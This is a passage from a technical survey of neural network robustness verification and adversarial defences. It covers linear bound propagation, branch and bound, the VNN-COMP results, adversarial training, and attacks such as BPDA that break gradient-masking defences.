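On a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP, at radius 8/255, IBP gave a certified accuracy of 29.90%. CROWN-IBP gave 14.34% with the area rule and 29.99% with slope 0. LBP with the area rule certified nothing, and its average lower bound on the margin was about −246,000. The bound is this low because each loose interval produces looser lines in the next layer, so the looseness multiplies through the network.

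Even the repaired method gained only 0.09 percentage points, because most neurons in this network were inactive for every input in the set, and all the methods treat such neurons identically. Lyu and colleagues found that more than 95% of neurons were unstable in a normally trained network. Linear bounds in that network were several orders of magnitude tighter than interval bounds, and the area rule usually did better than slope 0.

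### Zonotopes

Zonotopes can also track shared inputs. A zonotope describes the values of a layer as a centre plus multiples of noise terms, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. Neurons that share a noise term vary together, so a zonotope preserves dependence between neurons that a box would lose. The verifier can propagate a zonotope through an affine layer exactly. At an unstable ReLU, it encloses the graph between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and adds a new noise term to cover the gap.

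In the example at radius 1, x1 and x2 are themselves noise terms. The three ReLUs add e1, e2 and e3, and the margin becomes

0.75 − 0.5x1 − 0.5e1 − 0.5e2 + 0.25e3

Its lowest value is −1, the same as backward substitution gives with α = 0.5. The two match because the lines are parallel, so the lower slope equals the upper one, which is 0.5 here. CROWN and DeepPoly dropped this restriction. On fully connected networks with up to seven layers, Zhang and colleagues certified radii 19% to 26% larger than those from Fast-Lin, an earlier method that used parallel lines, but took about twice as long.

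Zonotopes allowed early verifiers to handle sizeable networks. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, a zonotope verifier that accounts for floating-point rounding errors. It reached a verification accuracy of 97% on a network with 88,500 hidden units at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, in 133 seconds on average.

### Other activation functions and architectures

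Backward substitution works for any activation function that two lines can enclose. The sigmoid and tanh curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. On an interval of positive inputs, Zhang and colleagues use a tangent as the upper line and the chord between the endpoints as the lower line. On an interval of negative inputs, the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower line. If the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve on the positive side, and the lower line starts at the right endpoint and touches it on the negative side. A binary search finds the points of contact. In their experiments, these functions took only about 20% more computation than ReLUs. Some functions also allow a choice of slope. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that, for the absolute value,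 αz is a valid lower line for any α between −1 and 1.

Real architectures also have branches, such as residual connections that let a value skip several layers. Researchers at first derived the bounds for each architecture by hand. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a software library that automates this. The library represents the network as a graph of operations, and each type of operation needs one rule for passing linear bounds to its inputs. If several later operations use the same value, the library adds the coefficients from each of them before passing the bound further back. This resembles automatic differentiation, which applies one derivative rule per type of operation.

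The library supports DenseNets, ResNeXts and Transformers. It also supports perturbation sets that are not norm balls. For a sentiment classifier, the perturbations were synonym substitutions, and dynamic programming was used instead of the formulas above to compute the minimum of the linear bound.

### The convex relaxation barrier

No choice of slope raises the example's bound at radius 1 above −0.5. Other lines would not raise it above that value either, as long as the verifier encloses each ReLU separately in a convex set.

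At the input (0, 0), the relaxation allows a negative margin. The first ReLU's graph on [−2, 2] includes the points (−2, 0) and (2, 2). Any convex set containing the graph also contains their midpoint (0, 1), so the relaxation must allow an output of 1 for an input of 0. The same holds for the second ReLU, and the third can output its true value, 0. These outputs give a margin of 1.5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −0.5. The hidden intervals are already exact, so they cannot be tightened to raise this margin.

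Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) established the general form of this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that a large family of verifiers, including CROWN, DeepPoly, zonotopes and the method of Wong and Kolter, relax each activation separately. For ReLU networks, the triangle is the smallest convex relaxation of a single neuron, so for given hidden intervals, the linear program that uses it gives the best bound any of these verifiers can reach. They also proved that the same limit applies to verifiers that solve the dual problem, which searches directly for the best lower bound.

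They then measured how much the limit matters. They solved linear programs for every hidden neuron, to get the tightest intervals, and for every rival class. The whole computation took more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows some of their results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, with error rates converted to accuracies. Some of the exact solver's results are ranges because it had only an hour per problem and didn't always finish.

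| Training | Radius ε | Attack accuracy (PGD) | True robust accuracy | Certified (best separate relaxation) | Certified (Wong and Kolter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33–79.57% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63–83.75% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| For certification | 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

On the network trained against PGD attacks, the best possible relaxation of this kind certified almost 10 percentage points more than the fast method, but at least 27 points less than the exact solver. On the network trained for certification, all the methods gave nearly the same results. The barrier is therefore a serious obstacle to verifying networks that weren't trained for certification, but a much smaller one if the designer can choose the training method.

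### Bounding neurons together

Getting past the barrier requires using the inputs that neurons share. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still takes one neuron at a time but encloses its output as a function of all its inputs, rather than of their weighted sum alone. This gives tighter bounds than the triangle in general, and in experiments a fast algorithm based on it surpassed the best possible triangle bound. It does not help in the example, because at (0, 0) the relaxation still allows the first ReLU to reach 1, the average of its outputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the second to reach 1, the average of its outputs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

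These averages use different pairs of inputs. A relaxation that covers both neurons at once has to use the same inputs for both, and this rules out the false combination. Over the box the two outputs satisfy

ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ x1 + 1

To check this, note that the left side is always one of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2x1, depending on which neurons are on. None of these exceeds x1 + 1 when x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1. The separate upper lines gave x1 + 2, so the joint bound gains a full unit. With slope 1 for the third ReLU,

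m ≥ 1.5 − (x1 + 1) + x1 = 0.5

This bound equals the exact minimum and certifies robustness. For a general radius ε, the same argument gives a lower bound of 1.5 − ε, which stays positive until ε reaches the true limit of 1.5.

| Method | Bound at radius 1 | Certifies radii below |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −2.5 | 0.375 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Zonotope | −1 | 0.6 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
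| Triangle relaxation | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Joint bound on two ReLUs | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues used the same pair of neurons to introduce k-ReLU, a method that finds such constraints automatically for groups of k neurons. It first bounds sums and differences of the neurons' inputs. In this example, it would bound (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) by 2, whereas the separate intervals would allow 4. It then computes the smallest convex set that contains every on–off case of the group. There are 2^k cases, and the computation needed to combine them can also grow exponentially with k, so Singh and colleagues do this directly only for groups of two or three.

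The gains add up over many layers. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the box around the possible outputs had a volume of 4.5 × 10^14 with single neurons, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with triples. These volumes somewhat overstate the difference because each is the product of ten output interval widths. The intervals were about eight times narrower on average with triples than with single neurons.

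*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) replaced the exact convex sets with approximations that take less computation and extended the idea to any activation function. It verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks and up to 34% more on tanh networks.

### What joint relaxations can express

For a network with one hidden layer, a joint relaxation of the whole layer is always exact. The margin is a linear function of that layer's outputs, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex set containing it. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that layer-by-layer relaxation can be inexact for deeper networks, using an example with two hidden neurons, u1 and u2. The inputs can produce the pairs (2, 0) and (0,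 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1). Later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. The smallest convex set containing the first layer's outputs includes (1, 1), where the value is 0, and a relaxation that handles each layer separately cannot remove this point afterwards.

Scaling the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several layers jointly doesn't solve the problem either. If a method jointly relaxes any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, adding enough layers that copy their inputs prevents the two critical parts of the network from being relaxed together. Mao and colleagues therefore call this a universal convex barrier. The proof checker Lean can verify versions of their proofs.

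Joint relaxations can handle some functions exactly that no single-neuron relaxation can, such as the maximum of two inputs. The network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) computes this maximum. With both inputs in [0, 1], the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. A relaxation that also takes x2 into account gives ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which lowers the upper bound to exactly 1. Only one neuron is unstable here, so a method that groups only unstable neurons, such as k-ReLU, would still return 1.5.

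Mao and colleagues proved that for every continuous piecewise linear function on a bounded polytope, some ReLU network computes it and has exact bounds under the best joint relaxation of each layer. Their construction adds a final stage that clips the output to its true range, so it is not a practical algorithm because it requires knowing the exact bounds in advance. A verifier can instead split the input set into pieces on which every layer's set of outputs is convex, since the best joint relaxation is exact on each such piece. In the worst case, this relaxation never needs more pieces than a relaxation of single neurons, and for some networks it needs exponentially fewer.

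## Branch and bound for exact answers

Linear bounds that treat each ReLU separately do not settle whether the example network is robust at radius 1. Branch and bound resolves such cases by splitting the perturbation set and bounding the margin on each part. These bounds are tighter because the inputs to unstable neurons cover shorter intervals on a smaller part, and some of these neurons become stable.

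### The loop

The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole perturbation set. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take an open case and compute a lower bound on the margin over it.
2. If the bound is positive, close the case.
3. If not, search the case for a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
4. Otherwise split the case in two and put both halves on the list.

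Once the list is empty, every point of the perturbation set lies in some closed case, and the closed cases together form the certificate.

Two kinds of split are common. An input split divides the range of one input variable. A neuron split picks an unstable ReLU with input z and creates one case with z ≤ 0, where the ReLU outputs 0, and another with z ≥ 0, where it outputs z. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer needs a relaxation.

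Neuron splits make the method complete for ReLU networks. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so after enough splits none of them is unstable. The margin is then a linear function of the input within each case, and for an ℓ∞ ball, linear inequalities define the set of inputs in that case, so a linear program can find the exact minimum. If the minimum is positive, the case is verified, and if it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Input splits can continue indefinitely, but the bounds approach the true minimum as the boxes shrink, so the loop still finishes unless the minimum margin is exactly zero.

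Branch and bound can take a very long time to finish. With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2^k combinations of on and off. If every split closes one of its two halves, k splits divide the problem into only k + 1 cases, but if no case closes, the number doubles at each level and passes a billion after thirty levels. The hardness results in the first section imply that no splitting rule avoids this growth on every network, unless P = NP.

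### The example network

Take the box of radius 1 again, and split first on the third ReLU, whose input is x1.

If x1 ≤ 0, the third ReLU is 0. The inputs of the other two now lie in [−2, 1] instead of [−2, 2], so the upper line for each is (z + 2)/3, and

m ≥ 1.5 − (2x1 + 4)/3 = 1/6 − 2x1/3

The lowest value is 1/6, at x1 = 0, and the case closes.

If x1 ≥ 0, the third ReLU equals x1. The other two have inputs in [−1, 2] and upper lines 2(z + 1)/3, so

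m ≥ 1.5 − (4x1 + 4)/3 + x1 = 1/6 − x1/3

At x1 = 1 this is −1/6, and the case stays open. The verifier splits it on x1 + x2. When x1 + x2 ≤ 0 the first ReLU disappears, which leaves

m ≥ 1.5 − 2(x1 − x2 + 1)/3 + x1 = 5/6 + x1/3 + 2x2/3

with a lowest value of 1/6, at (0, −1). When x1 + x2 ≥ 0 the bound is 5/6 − 2x1/3 − x2/3, which falls to −1/6 at (1, 1). One more split, on x1 − x2, removes the last relaxation. The margin is then exactly 1.5 − x2 on one side and 1.5 − x1 on the other, and neither falls below 0.5.

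| Closed case | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0 | 1/6 |
| x1 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 1/6 |
| x1 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0.5 |
| x1 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 0.5 |

These four cases cover the box, so together they prove robustness. The smallest of the four bounds is 1/6, below the true minimum of 0.5, because the verifier stops working on a case once the sign is determined.

Splitting only the inputs would also have worked, but it would have taken five boxes. After the split on x1, dividing the open half at x2 = 0 gives a bound of 0 on both sides, and each side closes after one more cut, at x1 = 0.5. The difference can become very large with more inputs, so input splits suit networks with few inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

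### Choosing what to split

The immediate gain from a split is only a rough guide to the size of the final tree. Suppose the verifier had split first on x1 + x2 instead of x1. The negative side would have a bound of 0 and the positive side a bound of −0.5, no better than before the split, whereas splitting on x1 leaves a worst case of −1/6. But after splitting on x1 + x2, the verifier could split both sides on x1 − x2, and all four cases would close with bounds of at least 0.5. That is the same number of closed cases needed when starting with x1.

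Measuring even that gain is slow, because it takes two bound computations for every unstable neuron. BaBSR, a rule from Rudy Bunel and colleagues, instead uses the coefficients of one backward pass to estimate how much each neuron's relaxation lowers the bound. In the example, the upper lines of the first two ReLUs each lower the constant by 1, while the third ReLU's lower line leaves it unchanged, so such a score favours x1 + x2 or x1 − x2. Filtered smart branching, from Alessandro De Palma and colleagues, uses such scores to shortlist neurons, then computes quick bounds for those.

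### Split constraints as multipliers

Splitting a neuron adds an inequality that the bound has to take into account. Suppose the first two ReLUs are on and the third is off, which requires x1 ≤ 0. The margin is then 1.5 − 2x1, and its minimum over the whole box is −0.5, at x1 = 1, which violates the inequality. A verifier that ignored the inequality could not certify this case, and it would have no unstable neurons left to split.

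The remedy is a Lagrange multiplier. For any β ≥ 0, the term βx1 is never positive inside the case, so adding it to a lower bound keeps the bound valid:

m ≥ 1.5 − 2x1 + βx1

Over the box, the right-hand side is at least 1.5 − |2 − β|. The multiplier β = 2 maximizes this lower bound, giving 1.5. The bound is exact because (0, 0) is the only point that satisfies all three conditions.

β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this inside backward substitution. When the substitution reaches a neuron that the case has fixed as off, it adds βz to the bound, and for a neuron fixed as on it subtracts βz. Each split neuron has its own multiplier. The method then replaces z by its definition in terms of earlier layers, as it does with every other term, and ends with a linear function of the input. Gradient ascent improves the multipliers together with the slopes α. The bound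 is valid for any nonnegative multipliers, so the search can stop early, and a graphics processor can handle many cases at once.

### Mixed-integer programming

One can also hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver, as Tjeng and colleagues did to compute the true robust accuracies in the first section. Their formulation gives each unstable ReLU, with input z in [l, u] and output y, a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

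y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 forces y = 0, and setting a = 1 forces y = z. The solver also uses branch and bound. It first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, so the four inequalities give the triangle relaxation from the previous section. It solves the resulting linear program, then picks an a whose value is fractional and tries setting it to 0 and to 1.

Mixed-integer programming therefore differs from β-CROWN mainly in how it bounds each case. Commercial solvers add many refinements to the linear program, but each program is slow to solve, and bound propagation processes far more cases in the same time. The two methods also combine well. For example, α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, with α-CROWN supplying the intervals for the hidden neurons. Tight intervals help because their endpoints, l and u, appear in the inequalities.

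### Cutting planes

Like splitting, cutting planes can tighten a relaxation. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that excludes part of the relaxation without excluding any possible counterexample. The joint bound from the previous section, ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ x1 + 1, is a cutting plane, and with it the example network needs no splits.

GCP-CROWN (Huan Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the multipliers of β-CROWN to general inequalities of this kind. A cut may involve several neurons in different layers and their on–off variables a. A mixed-integer solver can supply the cuts, and bound propagation on the graphics processor uses them.

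BICCOS, from 2024, obtains cuts from the branching. When a case closes, no counterexample has that combination of on and off neurons. This fact alone is of little use because the other branches already differ from the closed one, so BICCOS tries to close the case with fewer conditions. In the example, the third closed case requires x1 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0. Without x1 ≥ 0, the bound is still 0.5 if the third ReLU is given slope 1. The verifier can record that no counterexample has the first ReLU on and the second off, or a1 ≤ a2 in terms of their on–off variables. In a larger tree, this rule also applies to branches where x1 is negative. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, adapts a related technique from logic solvers called conflict-driven clause learning, which turns each closed case into a rule for the rest of the search.

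### Updating the hidden intervals

Recomputing the intervals after each split was easy in the example because only one affine layer precedes the ReLUs. In a deep network, it would take a new round of backward passes for every case. β-CROWN could in principle optimise these intervals too, but hidden neurons usually outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), existing verifiers therefore computed the intervals once at the start and kept them fixed.

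The method reuses the linear bounds from the first pass. These bound every hidden neuron in terms of the input and stay valid on any part of the perturbation set. The verifier only has to minimise or maximise them again over a smaller region, defined by linear inequalities of the form g·x + h ≤ 0.

Relaxed clipping, the variant of the two that needs less computation, shrinks the input box to the smallest box that still contains every point satisfying the inequality. In the case x1 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x2 can be at most 0, so the box becomes [0, 1] × [−1, 0]. On this box x1 − x2 lies in [0, 2], which makes the second ReLU stable, and the bound rises from 1/6 to the exact value of 0.5.

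The inequality can also come from the output. At a counterexample the margin is at most 0, and so is any lower bound on it. In the case x1 ≥ 0 the lower bound was 1/6 − x1/3, which is at most 0 only if x1 ≥ 0.5. The verifier can discard the rest of the box. On what remains, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie in [−0.5, 2], and the new bound is

m ≥ 0.7 − 0.6x1 ≥ 0.1

This closes the case without another split, so the whole proof needs two closed cases instead of four.

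Complete clipping keeps the inequality itself instead of replacing it with a box. For a neuron with linear lower bound a·x + c, over a box with centre x̂ and half-widths ε_j, the tightened bound is

L* = max over β ≥ 0 of (a + βg)·x̂ − Σ_j |a_j + βg_j| ε_j + c + βh

This replaces a linear program over all n inputs with a search over one number, β. The expression is a concave, piecewise-linear function of β, with corners where some a_j + βg_j equals 0. Sorting the corners and finding the highest one takes on the order of n log n steps. With several inequalities, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time.

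Zhou and colleagues compared their method with the commercial solver Gurobi inside the same branch-and-bound loop. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round even when limited to ten iterations, while their method took 0.0028 seconds to produce bounds of similar accuracy. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing the intervals in full could take 10 seconds per case, compared with 0.3 seconds when the verifier reused the stored linear bounds. In the most favourable benchmarks, clipping reduced the number of cases by 96%.

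### The 2026 and 2025 competitions

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, compares these methods on a common set of problems. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. All tools run on cloud machines of equal cost. The tool with the most points on a benchmark receives a score of 100 and the others receive a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. Tools get no extra points for finishing before the time limit. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for.

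The organisers presented the latest results in July 2026. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The table shows the top four of the thirteen tools and SuperSimple, which came ninth.

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
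| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic competition entry that runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The lack of splitting explains only part of the gap in proofs, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and several benchmarks leave out instances that CROWN alone can prove. Still, a plain attack was enough to find most of the counterexamples in the competition, while most proofs needed more than a single round of linear bounds.

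Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It combines zonotopes, optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT solved almost as many instances as PyRAT but scored zero on one text-classification benchmark because of penalties for wrong results.

The previous year's regular track was smaller, with 16 benchmarks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN won with 1566.9 points and 2,575 solved instances, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1430.2 points and 2,437 instances and PyRAT with 1228.4 points and 2,092 instances. The three ranked in the same order under a second scoring that tolerated tiny rounding differences in counterexamples. Point totals from the two years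 are not comparable because the maximum rose from 1,600 to 2,400.

Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools seemed to be converging on branch-and-bound frameworks that run linear bound propagation on graphics processors. Ladner and colleagues came to the same conclusion about the 2026 winners.

### Which instances remain unsolved

α,β-CROWN failed to solve 209 of the 3,373 instances in 2026, and 205 of these came from seven benchmarks.

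| Benchmark | Time limit per instance | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 100 s | 123 of 200 | 77 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 100 s | 160 of 200 | 40 |
| CORA (fully connected image classifiers) | 30 s | 152 of 180 | 28 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 100 s | 177 of 200 | 23 |
| Networks with certified training | 360 s | 38 of 60 | 22 |
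| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 480 s | 36 of 45 | 9 |
| Object detection (YOLO) | 300 s | 66 of 72 | 6 |

These rates understate how often the verifier succeeds on ordinary test images. The transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that simple linear bounds can certify, and the certified-training benchmark oversamples slow instances.

Size alone does not explain the failures. The transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, while α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances on an image classifier with 138 million. Transformers contain operations such as softmax that cannot be split into a finite number of linear pieces. An extension of α,β-CROWN called GenBaB can split the input range of such an operation, but each part is still curved and needs a relaxation. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. No other tool contradicted it, but the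 benchmark's designers had removed images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

On the traffic-sign networks, which use a sign function instead of ReLUs, the tools found counterexamples but no tool proved a single property.

Other problems that once looked hard now take little time. On the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied, some of the original runs took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Four tools solved all 100 instances of a benchmark that encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much as the hardness proof does. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks into equivalent ones with more unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of its instances, but PyRAT solved only 78%.

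For networks with certified training, a full test run is more informative than the competition sample. In the 1,000-second runs described in the first section, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images (5%) across all six networks. The timeout rate was about 1.3% on both CIFAR-10 networks for radius 8/255, well below the rates for radius 2/255. Timeouts were more common on the wider network than on the narrower one for both TinyImageNet (4.0% against 2.4%) and CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255.

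## Empirical defences and how attacks test them

Verifiers are slow on large networks and often fail on networks not trained for certification. Most work on robust image classifiers therefore uses empirical defences, which change the training, the architecture or the input. Their designers report accuracy under attack, which a better attack can lower. Adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst inputs an attack can find, is the most reliable and widely used empirical defence, according to *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

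### Training against an attack

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network's prediction for input x moves away from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed lowering the worst loss in the perturbation set instead:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max of L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ in the perturbation set ]

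The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. The inner problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they approximate it with PGD. For an ℓ∞ ball, each step is

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇L(θ, x^t, y)) )

The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. PGD uses only its sign, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size α, in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has left the box back to the nearest edge. PGD usually starts from a random point in the box. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε from the original input.

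Adversarial training runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights using the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies this update, because it implies that the gradient at a perturbation that exactly maximises the loss is also a gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply, since ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

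Madry et al. (2018) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, using seven PGD steps. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy under attack was 56.1% with FGSM, 50.0% with seven steps of PGD and 45.8% with twenty. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against PGD ended up assigning every image to the same class.

### What the training loss leaves unproved

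PGD returns one point of the perturbation set, and the loss at that point cannot exceed the maximum:

L(θ, x_PGD, y) ≤ max of L(θ, x′, y)

Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. This bound can fall because the network has become more robust or because PGD has become worse at finding the maximum. Certified training, the subject of the next section, minimises an upper bound or a mix of the two bounds.

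Mądry and colleagues checked whether PGD was missing points with much higher loss. For each of five test images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different points, but with similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. An exact solver can sometimes determine whether an adversarial example exists, but often only on small networks. Even on the small PGD-trained MNIST network that Salman and colleagues studied, exact search left the true robust accuracy uncertain by about 18 percentage points.

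A network trained against a weak attack often withstands that attack but fails against a stronger one. Robey (2024) reports in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM had 94% accuracy under FGSM but only 1.5% under ten steps of PGD. Mądry and colleagues had seen similar behaviour and attributed it to the narrow range of inputs that FGSM produces, which a network can learn to recognise. This collapse is now called catastrophic overfitting, and it can't be detected from clean accuracy, which stays high.

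One-step training is attractive because it is much faster, and recent versions can avoid the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a one-step method that collapsed in half of its runs without a safeguard. With the safeguard, a ResNet-18 reached 50.44% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with 50.51% for a multi-step method.

### Gradient masking

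Gradient attacks can fail even on the example network. As the first section showed, PGD started at (−0.5, 0) stays there and reports a margin of 1.5, although (1, 1) is in the same box and has a margin of 0.5. Every ReLU is off inside the triangle with vertices (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so PGD gets stuck wherever it starts in that triangle, which covers a quarter of the box at radius 1. An attack that starts at the original input (0, 0) also fails, because most software sets the derivative of a ReLU at zero to 0.

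From any starting point outside the triangle, PGD with small steps reaches the true minimum of 0.5. One random start therefore fails with probability 1/4, and ten random starts all fail about once in a million attempts, so restarts are enough here. They become nearly useless if a defender rounds x1 and x2 to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before the first layer. The output is then constant on small squares, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists, and PGD never leaves its starting point.

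At radius 2 the original network is not robust, because its margin at (2, 0) is −0.5. Rounding does not change that point, so the defended network also fails there. However, PGD started from (0.3, 0.1) does not move and returns a margin of 1.2.

This is gradient masking, in which the network lacks gradients that an attack can use. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), masking may make optimisation-based attacks fail without shrinking the space of perturbations that fool the network.

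An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get around it by treating its derivative as 1. This approximation is reasonable because rounding changes each number by at most 0.05, so the output stays close to the input. The forward pass still includes the rounding, and only the gradient computation skips it. Starting from (0.3, 0.1), the attack now increases x1 to 2, where the margin is negative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this technique as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

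### The record of broken defences

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues presented defensive distillation, an early and influential defence, in 2016. They trained one network, then trained a second on the class probabilities the first had produced. They divided all the scores by a constant called the temperature during training but not at test time, so the scores at test time were very large. With a temperature of 100, a lead of 2 for the correct class becomes a lead of 200, and its rival's probability falls from 12% to about e^−200, which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss then vanishes too. In the same year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke the defence with attacks that used the scores instead of the probabilities.

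Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, leaving out defences with proofs. Seven of the nine defences relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, using the perturbation sets from the original papers.

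The table gives some of their results. The accuracies are for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The rows cannot be compared with one another.

| Defence | How it changes the classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | As above | 80% | 30% |
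| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it, for example from patches of clean images | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards ones that a generative model considers likely | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each type of defence. Thermometer encoding turns a brightness of 0.66 into 1111110000. This code changes in jumps as brightness varies, so they used BPDA with a smooth version of the encoding. For randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, switches off neurons at random, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step based on one draw. Averaging ten draws per step reduced its accuracy to 0% at a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255.

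The partly broken defence was Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST image with the closest one that a generative model can produce. The attack succeeded on 45% of images. The two papers without obfuscated gradients both trained on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness that either paper claimed, and measured 47% accuracy under attack for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered this accuracy to 30%. The designers of the combined defence had trained it against a weak attack.

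Some of the original papers contained evidence of the problem. Adversarial images made for a different network had reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, while a direct attack had left it at 80%. An attacker with full access can also use those transferred images, so a direct attack that does worse must be missing something. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs:

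- a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none;
- the attack does not reach 100% success even when it may change the image without limit.

The rounded example network shows the second sign. At radius 2, random sampling soon finds points with a negative margin, while PGD from the centre finds none.

### Adaptive attacks

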